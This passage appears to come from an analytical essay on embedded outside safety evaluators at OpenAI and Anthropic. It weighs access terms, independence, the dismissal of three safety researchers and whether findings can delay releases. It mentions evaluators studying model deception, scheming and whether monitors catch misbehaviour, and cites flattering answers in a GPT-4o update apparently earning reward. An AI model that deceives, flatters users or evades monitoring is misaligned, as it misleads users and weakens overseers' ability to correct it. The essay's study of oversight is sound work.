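That rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company a say over evidence that may exist only in its employees' memories. Apollo's right to report a refusal is a useful check, but readers wouldn't know what the employee had said.

METR has more freedom to choose its questions, since it can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and change its tests as it learns. It also plans to assess whether OpenAI's monitors would detect misbehaviour, though the two organisations hadn't settled the scope of that work when OpenAI announced it. Goodfire is closer to a specialist contractor, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve training. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

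### The agreements against the evaluators' conditions

Compared with the AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions, OpenAI's terms look like this:

| Condition | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have full editorial control, and no ownership ties, other significant business with the company or pay that depends on their findings | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the published evidence; it pays Apollo and Goodfire |
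| Several organisations bring different expertise and can disagree openly | Four organisations take part, all on technical safety |
| Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, speak freely to the board, and accept only narrow, time-limited redactions | Apollo can explain its terms and the effect of redactions; a board committee can read full reports and talk to evaluators |
| Evaluators have protection from lawsuits and loss of funding after unflattering findings | The announced terms include no such protection |
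| Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do similar work | Apollo's access covers agreed models, periods and questions, and approved staff |

OpenAI does best at using several evaluators and giving them a route to the board. The board's Safety and Security Committee can read reports without the public redactions, so its members can act on evidence that outsiders will never see. OpenAI does worst on access, even though Altman had promised evaluators roughly what the fifth condition requires.

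Payment doesn't by itself break the Forum's rules, which prohibit pay that depends on the result. Goodfire is a harder case. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Its refusal is some evidence of independence, but an organisation that a developer pays for technical help and has tried to buy isn't an obvious choice to judge that developer impartially.

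Apollo's agreement also falls short of what Apollo itself has asked for:

- Access: Apollo wants evaluators to have an employee's access to all relevant data, records and documents, even if the developer would rather hide something unfavourable. In the pilot, OpenAI decides what is relevant to the agreed questions.
- Duration: Apollo has called for persistent access, but the pilot lasts four months.
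- Openness: Apollo regards the freedom to explain its terms and limits in public as essential, and the agreement allows this.
- Conflicts of interest: Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and refuses work that would misrepresent its results. The announced terms are compatible with both rules, although the fee gives Apollo as an organisation an interest in keeping OpenAI as a client.

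Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, and both organisations then accepted places in OpenAI's programme. The organisations may have thought partial access was better than none.

### Complaints and replies

In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised the assessments as very narrow and said only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews so valuable because an employee can mention a problem the evaluators had never thought to look for.

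OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for giving them statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

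A team that studies checkpoints, training data and reward records has deep access by the standards of earlier outside testing. It still has less access than an employee if it can't read ordinary messages or talk freely with staff. With a narrow question, six people with four months can study subversion in more depth than if they tried to cover everything that could go wrong at OpenAI. But OpenAI helped choose the question and the models, so a reassuring answer applies only to that question and those models.

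Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible. He also thinks it breaks Altman's September promise, and points out that OpenAI's announcement mentioned its commitments under the White House accord but not that promise. His reading of the terms seems fair, though OpenAI could still keep the promise later if it treats the pilot as a beginning.

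### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The list of approved contacts drew particular attention because OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked with outside safety groups. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang lost their jobs around the beginning of October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the secret designs of its models. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to that person to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

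In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It referred to a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' own account. OpenAI denied dismissing the researchers for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that reason. It later spoke of a pattern of misconduct but gave no public details.

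The researchers deny leaking secrets and say they never received a written explanation. In a post included in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was actually fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor agents' reasoning, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

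The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI hasn't released its evidence. It may have legal reasons to withhold it, but it may also have used a minor breach to get rid of three critics.

The effect on embedded evaluation doesn't depend entirely on the answer. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Evaluators need candid conversations as much as the social scientists who used STIR did, and they have less time to earn trust if the subject is a possible safety failure. An employee who has just watched Korbak leave might reasonably decide to answer only the questions they are asked.

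In their parting recommendations, the three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models and support open discussion with other safety researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* also quotes their request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Its approved list provides one clear rule, which could protect the people on it from a later accusation but gives everyone else a reason to keep quiet.

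### Money, leaks and independence

By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions during 2024, according to CNBC (2026). It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Donations on this scale let METR work without fees from developers, but it had fewer than 50 full-time staff to study companies that employ thousands.

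Smaller organisations may not have that choice. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked what happens to an auditor's business after it publishes an unfavourable report. Anthropic is paying Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, to evaluate it, but says that in the long term a shared fund or governments should provide the money. With a shared fund, an evaluator's income would no longer depend directly on satisfying the company it evaluates. The policy organisation Fathom proposes that governments also license evaluators, an idea that California has begun to put into law.

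An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the company for permission to work. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. METR and Redwood's admission about the Hugging Face report suggests that this pressure can affect even evaluators whom the company doesn't pay. A legal right of access would help more with this problem than a larger budget would.

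Developers fear that an evaluator could take their secrets to a competitor. They have discussed having staff watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would strain such a small profession. Apollo argues for outside evaluators partly because they can build specialist knowledge and use it at several companies, and METR has made agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. A ban that applied only to individuals would be more manageable than one that applied to whole organisations.

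A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the companies' most valuable secrets can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. A list of forbidden subjects therefore can't always settle what should stay confidential. As a compromise, a company could let a few evaluators see the sensitive material and publish only their conclusion, but readers would then have to trust the evaluators' judgement and the company's redactions.

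### Anthropic and other companies

Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September. Faculty's staff were to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic was then still working out what the evaluators could see and how they would report it.

In October Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that sounds closer to Amodei's pledge. The Wall Street Journal describes "employee-like access", including office space, hardware, and internal tools and systems. Anthropic said employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. Staff can therefore assume they may discuss any subject that isn't excluded. At OpenAI, by contrast, Apollo's evaluators have to start with people and questions the company has approved.

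The exception for architectures still matters. The three researchers who left OpenAI had warned that new architectures could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. An evaluator who can't ask about the design may have trouble telling whether a company is about to lose an important way of monitoring its models. Anthropic's fear of leaks is also reasonable, since a good architectural idea may take only a few sentences to explain.

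The Forum's letter also refers to supportive posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI. Such posts commit a company to very little until the company names an evaluator, agrees what the evaluator can see and accepts that some findings may be embarrassing.

### Whether the findings can delay a release

Embedded evaluators can warn OpenAI's researchers, report to the Safety and Security Committee and publish their conclusions, but the announced terms don't require OpenAI to get their approval before training or releasing a model. The company could release a new model during Apollo's four months without breaking any published commitment to Apollo.

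Apollo designed its approach partly to avoid delays. It argues that evaluators can study training while it continues, so companies have less reason to object than they do to a long test of the finished model. This makes access easier to get, especially while evaluators are still developing their methods. It also means that the schedule never requires anyone to wait for the evaluators' results. A company could adopt Apollo's method and add a mandatory wait later, for example by requiring an evaluator's report before training continues past a certain level of capability.

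The evaluators could still cause a delay in practice. The board committee might intervene after a serious finding, or the finding might make a safety case impossible to defend. Publication can add pressure, though a report published months after a release can't change that release. METR and Redwood's summer pilot led OpenAI to fix weaknesses in its monitoring, but this isn't evidence that the company would postpone a popular model at their request.

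Transluce plans to study this question more directly in 2027 by examining how OpenAI uses its alignment tests when deciding whether a model is ready for release. If it can trace a few bad results through to the final decision, it could show whether they changed anything or whether managers found reasons to proceed. Readers would learn more from two or three well-documented disagreements than from a long list of tests that models passed.

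### Social effects

The evaluators at OpenAI will study deception, monitoring, model internals and alignment tests. None of the announced tasks covers emotional reliance, unequal performance or effects on work, and the programme has no role for users or other people a model affects. The Forum's letter calls for broader evaluation that covers a range of risks and includes investigating serious incidents of harm. Its signatories include specialists in discrimination, psychology and public participation.

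The organisations could do some of this work themselves. The letter links to a mental-health evaluation by Transluce as an early use of AEF-1, the voluntary evaluation standard. Deep access would help with such questions for the same reasons it helps with scheming. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, an outsider with the training records could have checked whether flattering answers were earning higher rewards.

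To study what happens over months of use, evaluators would need information about users as well as records of training. The Forum excludes user information from its demand for employee-level access to protect users' privacy. An embedded social scientist could instead work with summaries like those from Anthropic's Clio tool, and ask volunteers to discuss the conversations that the summaries can't explain.
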